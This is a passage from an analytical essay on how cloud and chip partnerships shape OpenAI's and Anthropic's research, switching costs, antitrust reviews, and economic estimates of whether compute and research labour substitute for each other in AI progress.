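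OpenAI published its first measurements of its Jalapeño chip in August. ICT Business' *OpenAI Says Its Jalapeno Chip Beats Nvidia GB300* reports that Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as the Nvidia Blackwell systems OpenAI tested, and responded 1.7 to 3.6 times faster. At peak throughput, 100 megawatts of Jalapeño chips could therefore do the work of 150 to 190 megawatts of those Nvidia chips. This matters to OpenAI because, according to SemiAnalysis, electrical power limits its capacity more than money does. SemiAnalysis also notes that the tests didn't include the newest and largest open models.

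OpenAI based the comparison on each chip's official power rating. Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts but used no more than 550 in the tests, so its real advantage could be larger, depending on how far Nvidia's chips also stayed below their ratings.

Jalapeño's network could influence how OpenAI designs its models. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* reports that chips can exchange data at 600 GB per second within a rack of 128, but at 200 GB per second across a group of 2,048. In the formula for DeepSeek's model, those speeds give limits of about 810 and 270 tokens per second, so OpenAI has a reason to keep all of a model's experts in one rack. This is probably not much of a restriction, because one rack has about 27.6 terabytes of memory and a trillion-parameter model can fit in half a terabyte.

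OpenAI's choice to build an inference chip first may matter more. Cheaper inference lets OpenAI afford more research on long reasoning, AI agents and reinforcement learning, but it doesn't directly help with pretraining. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia because Jalapeño isn't designed for training new models.

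The first product of the partnership that OpenAI and the chipmaker Cerebras announced in January 2026 was Codex-Spark, a coding model that writes about 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras's chip, according to *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips*. OpenAI was already developing coding models, so Cerebras probably influenced this model's speed and size more than the decision to work on coding.

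### What partners want to sell

A cloud company earns more when its customers use more AI, so it has a reason to prefer models that businesses will run all day. Coding models and agents meet this need because a single job can use a huge number of tokens. Low-cost models make it worthwhile to use AI for simpler tasks that wouldn't justify the price of a frontier model. Large companies also want features such as access controls and monitoring before they connect a model to their systems.

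The FTC study documents some of these commercial aims. Cloud providers wanted "the most capable models in the world" on their platforms, and developers wanted to reach the providers' business customers. At least one developer intended to put its models on cloud platforms ahead of its own service.

Amazon announced in April that its customers can now use Anthropic's full developer platform with the access controls and monitoring they already have. Amazon's examples of successful use are a customer-service assistant at Lyft and a tool that searches drug-development documents at Pfizer. The announcement is good evidence that a partner can influence which product features a developer builds. It is weaker evidence that a partner can influence the developer's research, because an engineer who connects Claude to Amazon's billing system might not otherwise have worked on training methods.

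Financing could have a stronger effect, because some of Google's promised funding for Anthropic depends on revenue targets. Suppose Anthropic has enough spare chips for one of two projects. One would make Claude's coding 20% cheaper within six months. The other would develop a new kind of model that might be much better in four years but will probably fail. Funding that depends on near-term revenue makes the coding project more attractive, even if no partner mentions either project. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has made such a choice to reach a target.

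Decisions made during a chip shortage would be the best test of how partners influence research, because a developer short of chips has to turn something down. The clearest documented case involves a cloud provider whose executives didn't want to "double-spend" on generative AI, though they were worried about money rather than a lack of chips.

The evidence from developers is less direct. If OpenAI did limit GPT-5's training to save time, the pressure came from competitors, not partners. At Anthropic, research kept most of the compute budget during the shortage, so sales didn't crowd out research as a whole, although they may have affected which projects got the chips. Developers have little reason to announce that they dropped a project to suit a partner, so there may well be cases outsiders don't know about.

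### Whether developers would have made the same choices anyway

Developers may choose partners that suit plans they already have. Anthropic was working with Annapurna before Amazon invested in Anthropic, according to Semafor. Soon after Anthropic was founded in 2021, Annapurna lent the company's researchers a first-generation Trainium chip for a weekend. That weekend, an Anthropic employee found a flaw in the compiler, the software that turns a program into instructions for the chip. Anthropic was evidently already interested in this kind of work, and good at it, before Amazon invested.

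Amazon's investment seems to have influenced Anthropic's choice of chips. The Decoder reports that Anthropic agreed to use more Amazon chips and work directly with Annapurna, Amazon's chip design unit, in exchange for an investment of up to $8 billion. Anthropic might have used Amazon's Trainium chips without the deal, but probably fewer of them.

Anthropic would very likely have made coding a priority without its partners, though they may have helped it pursue coding faster. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. That plan requires excellent coding models whether or not Amazon's customers want them. Programmers also spend heavily on Claude Code, which they buy directly from Anthropic.

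Using several kinds of chip also weakens each partner's influence. If an experiment runs poorly on Trainium, Anthropic can run it on Nvidia GPUs or TPUs instead. OpenAI uses chips from Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras as well as its own, and Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it was also looking to design chips, according to Axios. Partners sometimes encourage this variety. The FTC found that at least one provider saw its partnership as a way to make sure a major developer wasn't training only on a competitor's chips.

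Using several kinds of chip can also narrow a developer's choices. If Anthropic wants one version of Claude to run efficiently on three kinds of chip, its researchers have to avoid operations that are very slow on any of them. All three are good at the large matrix calculations that Transformers rely on, so an idea that needs very different hardware may be slow on every chip Anthropic has, however many suppliers it uses.

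## What happens when suppliers are also competitors

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing to Anthropic and OpenAI, but they also build models that compete with Claude and GPT. According to the FTC, one of the three noted internally that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat from" it. The risk to a developer depends largely on how hard it is to switch to another supplier.

### The cost of leaving

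Spending commitments are the most obvious obstacle, because a developer that moves its work still has to pay for the capacity it promised to buy. Suppose a developer spends $5 billion a year with Provider A and has promised to spend at least $3 billion a year for three more years. Provider B would do all the same work for $4 billion. If the developer moved everything, it would pay B $4 billion a year and still owe A $3 billion, for a total of $7 billion. It would do better to move only the $2 billion of work above its commitment, which B would do for $1.6 billion, saving $400 million a year.

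Moving also costs money. Engineers have to rewrite software, copy data and run both systems until the new one is reliable. If this costs $600 million and the lower price saves $1.2 billion over three years, the developer still gains by moving. But if B were only 10% cheaper, the saving would just cover the cost of moving. Provider A can therefore charge up to about 11% more than B without losing the developer's business. A contract may fix the price of committed capacity, so the developer is most exposed to a price increase when it renews the contract or needs more capacity than it ordered.

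Much of the technical difficulty of switching suppliers comes from software written for one kind of chip. Amazon's Neuron software works only with Amazon's chips, just as CUDA works only with Nvidia's. When FTC staff wrote their report, Amazon offered Trainium only in its own data centres, so a developer that left Amazon's cloud also had to switch to different chips. Cloud companies may also charge egress fees for moving stored data out.

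FTC staff give OpenAI's move to Azure as an example of how long changing cloud providers can take. OpenAI agreed to the move in July 2019, and staff found a change labelled "move to azure" in its public code from December 2020, 17 months later. However, that code was for GPT-2, by then an old model, and Microsoft had announced OpenAI's dedicated supercomputer in May 2020, so the most important work had probably moved much sooner. Even a few months' delay could be expensive now, since most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old.

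Staff also suggested that developers may accept longer spending commitments than they otherwise would because the investment is part of the same deal. According to staff, cloud companies were by far the largest source of both money and computing for OpenAI and Anthropic, which left the developers few alternatives.

### Prices, rationing and information

Microsoft (2026) warns in its annual report that it may change "capacity allocations, deployment priorities, pricing, or other commercial arrangements" as it manages capacity shortages. Anthropic, as a customer, warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs", Forlini reports. In these documents, companies list almost everything that might go wrong, so neither warning is evidence that a supplier plans to do this.

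A supplier that owns part of a developer has some reason to treat it well, but a small stake may not be enough. Google owns 14% of Anthropic, and its contract caps the stake at 15%, according to Fortune (2026). Suppose Google could earn $1 billion by using a group of TPUs for Gemini, while Anthropic could earn $1.5 billion with the same chips and would pay Google $700 million of that in rent. Google would get the rent plus a 14% interest in the remaining $800 million, or about $812 million in total. It would do better to keep the chips, even though Anthropic would make more money with them. Google has to deliver what it has already sold, so this is mainly a problem when Anthropic wants to rent more chips.

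Developers have had trouble getting enough capacity, but there is no public evidence that Microsoft held chips back from OpenAI to train its own models. When OpenAI's leaders complained about Microsoft in 2024, Microsoft was short of capacity in general, and Amazon told investors that October that it didn't have enough chips either.

The FTC has better evidence of what suppliers can learn. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell their own models in the same cloud marketplaces as their partners' models, so they can see which models customers choose. At least one of them compared usage of its own models with usage of others and based business decisions on the results. A cloud company could use this data to copy a popular kind of model, or to avoid competing where another developer is already strong.

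In company documents, one provider described its partnerships as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive, and one company wrote about the risk of cloud providers "cloning" their partners' research. Staff didn't establish whether any provider had done so. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that suppliers may "gain insight" into its business and compute needs, which could help them compete with it.

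### Using several suppliers

Anthropic protects itself mainly by buying from suppliers that compete with one another. Its software, which it calls a "proprietary orchestration layer", assigns work to Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips across several clouds. If Google delivers capacity late, Anthropic can move some customer requests to Amazon's chips, because Claude already runs on them. A large training run is much harder to move at short notice.

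Each extra type of chip adds engineering work. If 50 engineers need three months to make a new model run well on one type, supporting four types would take 50 engineer-years per model instead of 12.5, and some of those engineers could have been helping with research. Anthropic may also get smaller discounts when it divides its orders. And because it has committed so much spending to the three big clouds, it can only threaten to move the work it hasn't committed to them.

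Smaller suppliers help, but they can't replace a large cloud company. Forkast reports that Anthropic signed a six-year, $10 billion deal with Volta Infra for 133 megawatts of hydro-powered capacity in Norway. That capacity is less than 3% of what Anthropic's April agreement with Amazon covers.

SpaceX could supply much more capacity than Volta, and it had a data centre ready to use. But it also develops Grok, and from early 2027 it could take the chips back for that with only 90 days' notice to Anthropic. According to Forkast, Anthropic has also held preliminary talks with Meta, which has its own models too.

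### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic Direct, the company's programme of leasing data centres from outside partners, is a more ambitious attempt to depend less on competitors. The rent on its five-year leases totals $125.2 billion, or about $25 billion a year before interest if all the leases ran at the same time. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending on all its compute at a rate of roughly $40 billion a year.

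Anthropic expects the programme to provide a growing share of its compute and to bring "long-term economic advantages". Anthropic could save money by avoiding the cloud companies' profit margins, although its landlords and lenders will want a profit too. It also gets more control over what goes into the buildings.

Some of Anthropic's new landlords have no competing AI models to favour. In August 2026, Anthropic, the investment manager Macquarie (2026) and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, announced Theseus Infrastructure, which will develop data centres and lease them to Anthropic under long-term agreements. Anthropic will be the main tenant at each site.

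Anthropic has found similar backing for chips. According to Epoch AI, investors led by Apollo-managed funds committed $34.5 billion of debt to buy more than 1 GW of TPU systems, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom supports $30 billion of this debt. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that support, so some were willing to rely on Anthropic's ability to pay.

Leasing TPUs from a separate equipment company makes Anthropic less dependent on Google's cloud, but Anthropic still needs Google to design good chips. It also can't move its Trainium work into the new buildings unless Amazon starts supplying Trainium outside its own data centres.

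Anthropic also takes on risks that a cloud company would normally bear. A cloud company can offer idle chips to its other customers, but Anthropic would have to find a tenant or keep paying rent on them. If a building opened late, its landlord might have no other capacity to offer.

### Why OpenAI looked beyond Microsoft

OpenAI wanted other suppliers mainly because it needed more capacity. Its 2023 contract required Microsoft to build a series of supercomputers and OpenAI to buy them. By 2024 the companies needed further agreements for more compute, according to *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority.

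In January 2025, Microsoft gave up full exclusivity and granted waivers that let OpenAI build capacity elsewhere, mainly for research and training. These waivers allowed the Stargate project to go ahead. OpenAI could therefore use other suppliers for research about 15 months before the April 2026 amendment let it sell its API through them.

Microsoft may have been glad to have help, because building everything OpenAI wanted would have tied up even more of its money in data centres for one customer. Oracle took on much of that risk. It also has less reason than Microsoft or Amazon to compete with OpenAI for chips, because it doesn't develop frontier models.

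### Microsoft's own models

Microsoft has tried to depend less on OpenAI too, partly by developing its own frontier models, Sweezy (2026) reports in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*. Microsoft's own models are called MAI. It also offers cloud customers more than 11,000 models, and its programming assistant, GitHub Copilot, includes models from Anthropic, Google and others, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft's AI business is booming*.

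Yet that summer a Microsoft executive, Jay Parikh, told engineers to use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by default in GitHub Copilot, saying this "helps us get greater value from our token investment". Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models gives it less reason to pay for another developer's, and means that a new MAI model has to compete with an excellent model Microsoft can already use.

Microsoft also earns most of its AI revenue from OpenAI, although the usual figure of 70% is an estimate. Where's Your Ed At explains that Bloomberg assumed Microsoft's AI business kept growing at the 123% rate reported in March, which would put its AI revenue at about $34 billion for the financial year. Microsoft disclosed $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI, or 71% of that total. If Microsoft's AI revenue were $40 billion, OpenAI's share would be 60%, and the share would fall below half only if AI revenue exceeded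 $48 billion.

Much of the money Microsoft receives from OpenAI pays for computing, so Microsoft can't replace it with a better model alone. If MAI took customers from OpenAI, Microsoft would gain their payments but lose some of its revenue share and some of OpenAI's spending on Azure. Its stake in OpenAI might also lose value. Microsoft therefore has good reasons to develop its own models as insurance and to sell them where OpenAI is weak, but less reason to drive OpenAI out of business.

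Microsoft also profits when OpenAI's competitors do well. Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026) reports that Microsoft's stake in Anthropic produced a $3.2 billion gain in the quarter to June, which accounted for about 7% of earnings per share. The Decoder's *Microsoft's AI revenue reportedly depends on OpenAI for 70 percent* reports that Microsoft has been promoting open-weight models, which anyone can download, and warning that a few proprietary models could capture the value of whole industries. Cheap models that run on many clouds would give Microsoft more to sell on Azure without making it dependent on one developer.

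### What competition authorities decided

The CMA has reviewed four of these partnerships, including one involving the French developer Mistral. It can intervene when one company gains at least "material influence" over another, the ability to affect its policy without controlling it. The law firm Weil notes that the AI cases let the CMA consider whether contracts, as well as shareholdings, could create such influence.

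| Partnership | Decision | Why the CMA took no further action |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | Microsoft had no material influence |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' combined share of supply were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had no material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had material influence but hadn't gained control |

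The CMA opened the OpenAI case in December 2023 because it thought Microsoft might have helped get Altman reinstated. OpenAI's board had dismissed him without telling Microsoft in advance. The CMA examined Microsoft's investment and role in governance, its supply of compute, and its rights to OpenAI's technology. It concluded that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" but didn't control OpenAI's commercial policy, partly because recent changes had made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft for compute.

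The CMA also wrote that OpenAI decides which models to develop and what research to pursue. This is evidence that Microsoft doesn't direct OpenAI's research, but it only describes formal responsibilities and doesn't rule out informal pressure.

The CMA stated that its decision on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was not a finding that "no competition concerns arise". It believed that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019, but it hadn't investigated then because the industry was young and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. By the time OpenAI had become important, the deadline for reviewing that gain in influence had passed.

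The EU's revenue thresholds for merger review can miss companies that are important but have low sales. Nvidia agreed in 2026 to buy Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about $12.9 billion. Hugging Face's annual revenue is only $150 million, too little to trigger a normal EU merger review. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that EU regulators are nevertheless scrutinising Nvidia's promise to keep the platform open to other companies' chips. The US Department of Justice is also asking whether the deal could tie developers to Nvidia.

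In June 2026 the European Commission announced its preliminary view that AWS and Azure should be "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, even though neither meets the law's numerical thresholds (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). Gatekeepers have extra duties, including a ban on using business customers' non-public data to compete with those customers. The ban would address one of Anthropic's worries, at least in Europe, but it wouldn't increase the supply of chips.

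The Commission's investigation pointed to customer lock-in and high switching costs, according to TechCentral.ie's *European Commission considers classifying AWS and Azure as gatekeepers* (2026). Open Markets Institute's *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services* welcomed the announcement and accused Amazon and Microsoft of locking in customers and shutting out competitors. ICLE's *Clouded Judgment* objects that the Commission confuses size with gatekeeper status and must still prove each of the law's conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic use many suppliers, which gives that objection some support, but few cloud customers can afford to use so many.

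The CMA is also investigating whether Microsoft has "strategic market status", which would allow the CMA to impose special rules on the company. *The £1,100 lock-in* (Adshead, 2026) describes AI as a major issue in the responses to that investigation.

### Whether partnerships shut out other developers

Critics argue that the partnerships make it harder for new developers to compete. In late 2023, AI developers reported waiting months to rent accelerators from the major cloud providers, and one said it was "literally not possible" to get them without an existing contract or payment in advance. The providers had promised much of their scarce capacity to a few large customers. Cloud providers have also hired people who might have led independent competitors. Within six months in 2024, the chief executives of the start-ups Inflection, Adept and Character.ai moved to Microsoft, Amazon and Google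 respectively.

The shortage is good evidence that start-ups had trouble getting compute, but it doesn't show that the partnerships caused most of that trouble. Chipmakers couldn't keep up with demand, so some buyers would have had to wait even without the partnerships. Large orders from OpenAI and Anthropic also gave cloud companies a reason to build more data centres, which may eventually leave more capacity for everyone. FTC staff couldn't tell whether start-ups' access had improved since 2023.

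Defenders of these deals reply that Google might have faced much weaker competition without them. This argument is most convincing for the early years, when OpenAI had no sales to pay for its own supercomputer and few investors would have lent it the money. DeepMind had become part of Google, but partnerships let OpenAI and Anthropic get computing power on a similar scale while remaining separate companies.

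Anthropic isn't completely independent of Google, which is both a shareholder and a supplier. But Google's shares carry no votes, and a cap on its stake prevents it from buying control. Anthropic also competes hard with Google's Gemini for business customers.

The partnerships probably increased the number of frontier developers, but they may also have made it harder for another to join them. A new company could still rent chips, and DeepSeek has shown how far a developer can get with fewer resources. But Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which could give a newcomer the kind of help that OpenAI received in 2019, all own shares in at least one of its competitors.

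## Why progress needs the resources together

People who say that AI progress needs its resources together mean that the resources are complementary. If a developer keeps adding one while the others stay fixed, each addition helps less than the one before. For example, a start-up with excellent researchers may not have enough chips to test their ideas, and a cloud company may have a million chips without the researchers to use them well.

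Economists often describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is research output, such as how fast a developer improves its methods, K is compute and L is research labour. The number a sets how much weight compute has, and r sets how easily compute and labour can replace each other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). Suppose a is 0.5 and a developer starts with one unit of each input, which gives an output of 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, then r is −1, and ten times as much compute gives:

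Y = [0.5 × 10⁻¹ + 0.5 × 1⁻¹]⁻¹ = 1/0.55 ≈ 1.8

The table shows the output for other elasticities, with labour still at one unit.

| Elasticity of substitution | r | 10 times the compute | 100 times the compute | Unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1 | 5.5 | 50.5 | No limit |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.7 | −0.43 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

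When r is 0, the formula would divide by zero, so economists use the value it approaches as r approaches 0, which is K^a × L^(1−a). In every row, ten times as much of both inputs gives ten times the output.

Returns fall in every row except the top one, but output has a ceiling only when the elasticity is below 1. At an elasticity of 1, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies output by 3.2, so a rich company could in principle make up for a shortage of researchers by buying more compute. At 0.5, the second tenfold increase adds only 9%, and output can never exceed twice its original level, however much the company spends on chips.

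The same function explains why two companies might want a partnership. Suppose one has ten units of compute and one of labour, and the other has one unit of compute and ten of labour. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, each produces 1.8 alone, or 3.6 in total, but if they pool their resources they produce 11. At an elasticity of 1, pooling raises their total from 6.3 to 11. If compute and labour are perfect substitutes, the total is 11 whether or not they pool.

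Capital and distribution don't appear in the formula because they help research mainly by paying for compute and labour. But a developer that raises $10 billion still needs time to build a data centre or assemble an experienced team, so a shortage of compute or talent can hold it back, at least for a year or two.

### Estimates from AI companies' spending

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from the choices of four companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data cover 2014 to 2024 and contain 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They fitted this equation, in which σ is the elasticity:

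ln(compute / researchers) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

If compute becomes half as expensive relative to researchers, and companies respond by using twice as much compute per researcher, σ is 1. If they use six times as much, σ is about 2.6. If they hardly change the mix, σ is close to zero, which suggests they need the two inputs in fixed proportions.

Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so compute and researchers looked like good substitutes. Even at that value, a tenfold increase in compute alone would raise output only 4.6-fold in the example above.

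Another version of the analysis replaces the amount of compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. If a company's research compute and the size of its training runs both grow tenfold, it can run no more of these experiments than before. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in the economic model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the company could also run more large experiments.

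The answers differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Compute became much cheaper, and companies shifted their spending towards it, as they would if it could replace researchers. Near-frontier experiments became more expensive because training runs grew so fast. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

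Whitfill and Wu repeated both calculations with different data and methods.

| Test | Elasticity with raw compute | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for other influences | 2.77 | 0.13 |

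The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar throughout, but recalculating compute prices lowers the raw-compute estimate to 0.89, which crosses the threshold of 1 between substitutes and complements. The standard error is 0.10, so the true value could easily be 1.

The near-frontier version has a more serious problem. Whitfill and Wu didn't have figures for each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, although that number is one of the two inputs whose effects they wanted to compare. They acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot.

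The ratio is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024, which implies that the rest of research and development used about nine times as much compute as the final training runs. The two sources probably classify research and training compute differently. An error in the ratio would affect the calculation only if it changed, because a constant error would cancel out.

The equation assumes that companies can buy as much compute as they want at the market price, which Whitfill and Wu took from cloud rental rates. OpenAI's and Anthropic's partnerships didn't fit this assumption, because their partners sometimes gave large private discounts and sometimes ran out of chips. If a company uses little compute because its partner can't deliver more, the equation treats the low use as the company's choice.

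Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with seven others, and it calls the 2025 findings "inconclusive". It says researchers still don't know whether the need for experimental compute grows as training runs get larger. The best test would be for a developer to give its teams random amounts of labour and compute and measure each team's progress. A much cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

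Forecasters have had to choose an assumption in the meantime. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which Whitfill co-wrote, assumes that experimental compute alone determines how fast methods improve, partly because this simplifies the model. Tadepalli leaves out experimental compute and examines only whether AI can replace human researchers.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, assumed an intermediate elasticity of substitution of 1 between compute and staff. They estimated that about two thirds of OpenAI's research spending went on compute and one third on staff. At that elasticity, and in a competitive market, these shares show how much each input contributes. Ten times the compute would then raise research effort about 4.6-fold (10^(2/3)), and ten times the staff about 2.2-fold. This fits the high value developers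 place on chips, but it depends on the assumed elasticity, which other researchers are trying to measure.

### How low the ceiling could be

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the same production function to calculate how much faster methods would improve if a developer had unlimited researchers but no extra chips. One estimate puts the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7, which would limit the speed-up to five or six times.

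Forethought considers that ceiling implausibly low for AI. Good researchers can get more from a fixed stock of chips by designing better experiments, testing ideas on smaller models and stopping failed runs early, while a factory has fewer ways to make up for missing machines through better planning. Researcher quality also matters. In a survey Forethought cites, the median estimate of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if a company's median researchers were all as good as its best. Forethought guesses that the elasticity is between about 0.83 and 1, which puts the ceiling at 32 times the current speed or higher.

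It also disputes the idea that only near-frontier experiments count. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run far fewer experiments at that scale than it could ten years ago. Methods don't seem to have improved more slowly as a result. This is a strong objection to an elasticity near zero but a weaker one to an elasticity of 0.7, because the number of researchers grew over the same period and could have partly made up for the drop in experiments.

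The evidence for falling returns is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular ceiling. All these estimates also extrapolate far beyond their data. Forethought notes that studies of other industries often cover only about twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas AI companies may soon change it by a factor of thousands.

### Where bottlenecks appear

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists five inputs that could hold progress back. Human researchers, inference by AI systems that help with research, and compute for experiments all contribute to better methods. Developers then combine those methods with data and training compute to make a more capable model. If these inputs are strong complements, a shortage of any one reduces the benefit of more of the others.

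A bottleneck can appear even when part of the work improves very quickly. In the paper's example, training has two necessary stages that each take half the compute. If AI cuts the compute needed for one stage to a tenth, the total falls from 1 to 0.55, so training becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that stage needed no compute at all, training would be only twice as efficient. The production function gives the same numbers at an elasticity of 0.5. AI is likely to help most with tasks where a computer can quickly check the result, such as making code run faster, while choosing a new model design may remain slow.

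Developers can now use compute to do some research labour, which is changing the balance between the two. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to coding by its own models had grown 100-fold in six months. Epoch AI found that on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, people working on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, merged code that would have taken very high effort. The share was 2% a year earlier. Whitfill and Wu used data ending in 2024 and assumed that AI did none of the research, so compute may now replace researchers more easily than it did in their sample.

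AI systems that do research still need chips for their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates how useful these systems would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or human staff. Each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain after the company's models had improved by about 16 points, or about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). According to the paper, the fourfold figure is too high, but the gain per point is likely to be rising.

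Coordination could become a bottleneck too. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argues that even millions of AI researchers might make limited progress if they can't divide the work well and combine the results.

Money can relieve some of these shortages. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* says that individual AI companies already clearly benefit from spending the revenue from better models on more chips and data. This is slower than improving software, though, because it requires building data centres.

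### Why inventors need other companies' assets

The production function describes how much progress a developer makes but not who earns money from it. In his 1986 article "Profiting from Technological Innovation", the economist David Teece tried to explain why inventors often earn little from a successful invention while imitators, customers and suppliers do well. For example, the British company EMI introduced the CT scanner but lost the market to companies such as General Electric that were better placed to sell and service medical equipment.

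*Capturing Value from Technological Innovation*, a book chapter on the same theory, sets out its three parts. The first is how hard the invention is to copy, whether because of patents or the technology itself. The second is whether the industry has settled on a standard design, after which competitors can concentrate on making the same kind of product more cheaply. The third is who owns the complementary assets needed to sell the invention, such as factories, sales networks and repair services. If an invention is easy to copy and a few companies own these assets, those companies can take most of the profit.

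AI methods are fairly easy to copy. Several other developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Most leading models also use some version of the Transformer. Teece's theory therefore predicts that much of the money will go to companies with data centres and large customer bases, which fits the cloud fees and revenue shares that OpenAI and Anthropic pay. But several cloud companies compete for the two developers' business, which limits how much any one provider can demand. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 while relying heavily on other companies' assets.

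A developer that invents a better method but must give most of the resulting income to its partners has less to spend on finding the next one. It can build its own assets, as OpenAI did with its Jalapeño chip, but this also costs money and takes engineers away from other work.

### Comparing developers by what they lacked

If the resources are complementary, a company short of one should fall behind even when it has plenty of the others, and should benefit greatly from getting more of it.

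| Company | What it had | What it lacked | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, Adept, Character.AI | Experienced researchers | Capital and compute on the leaders' scale | Their chief executives had moved to Microsoft, Amazon and Google |
| Microsoft | Capital, compute, distribution | A leading research team of its own | A strong pretrained model, MAI-Base-2 |
| Meta, Amazon | Capital, compute, distribution | A leading model | Meta had recruited heavily; Amazon had invested in Anthropic and OpenAI |
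| DeepSeek, Moonshot | Strong research | The best chips in large numbers | Close behind the leaders |
| Google | All four | Some extra compute, which it rents | Among the leaders |

#### Start-ups short of capital and compute

Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023, only slightly more than Amodei's estimate of the cost of training one frontier model the following spring. Adept said in 2024 that its original plan would have required a lot of attention to fundraising. Character.AI's chief executive, Noam Shazeer, had helped invent the Transformer, but he still went back to Google, which had far more compute.

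These companies had researchers talented enough that larger companies recruited them. But it is hard to say that a lack of compute caused all three to give up, because they also had far fewer customers than OpenAI, and a more popular product might have brought in the capital they needed. Shortages of compute, customers and capital can be difficult to separate because each tends to cause the next.

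The move of Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, to Microsoft is more informative. He joined in March 2024 to run Copilot and the company's other consumer AI work (新浪网, *DeepMind联合创始人加盟微软*, 2026). Microsoft had the money, data centres and customers that Inflection lacked. According to *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026), its Superintelligence team, led by Ali Farhadi, was building frontier models to make the company self-sufficient in the long term. The team had also recruited researchers from Ai2, a non-profit AI institute in Seattle.

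In October 2026, Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, told staff that the company's MAI-Base-2 was better than the pretrained model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had been trained with a quarter of the compute. MAI-Base-2 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 80 billion of them for each token, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026). Ehsan (2026) noted in *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* that the stock market barely reacted. MAI-Base-2 needed more training to become a finished product, and the comparison covered only how well the models predict patterns in data. In November, Microsoft AI announced a wider range of models in *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026).

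The result fits the claim that compute becomes more useful when a company adds strong researchers. Microsoft had plenty of compute for years without building a base model this good. But its contract gave it access to OpenAI's research methods, an advantage few companies could copy. It had also been free to pursue AGI independently for only a year, so before then it may have lacked permission and motivation as much as talent.

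#### Compute and customers without a leading model

At the end of 2025, Meta's AI laboratory had almost as much computing capacity as Anthropic, and Meta had far more users, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stronger models. Meta responded by hiring many researchers for its new Superintelligence Labs. In April 2026, Epoch AI wrote that it was too early to judge the results. Meta had reportedly discussed abandoning Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, and was working on a successor code-named Avocado.

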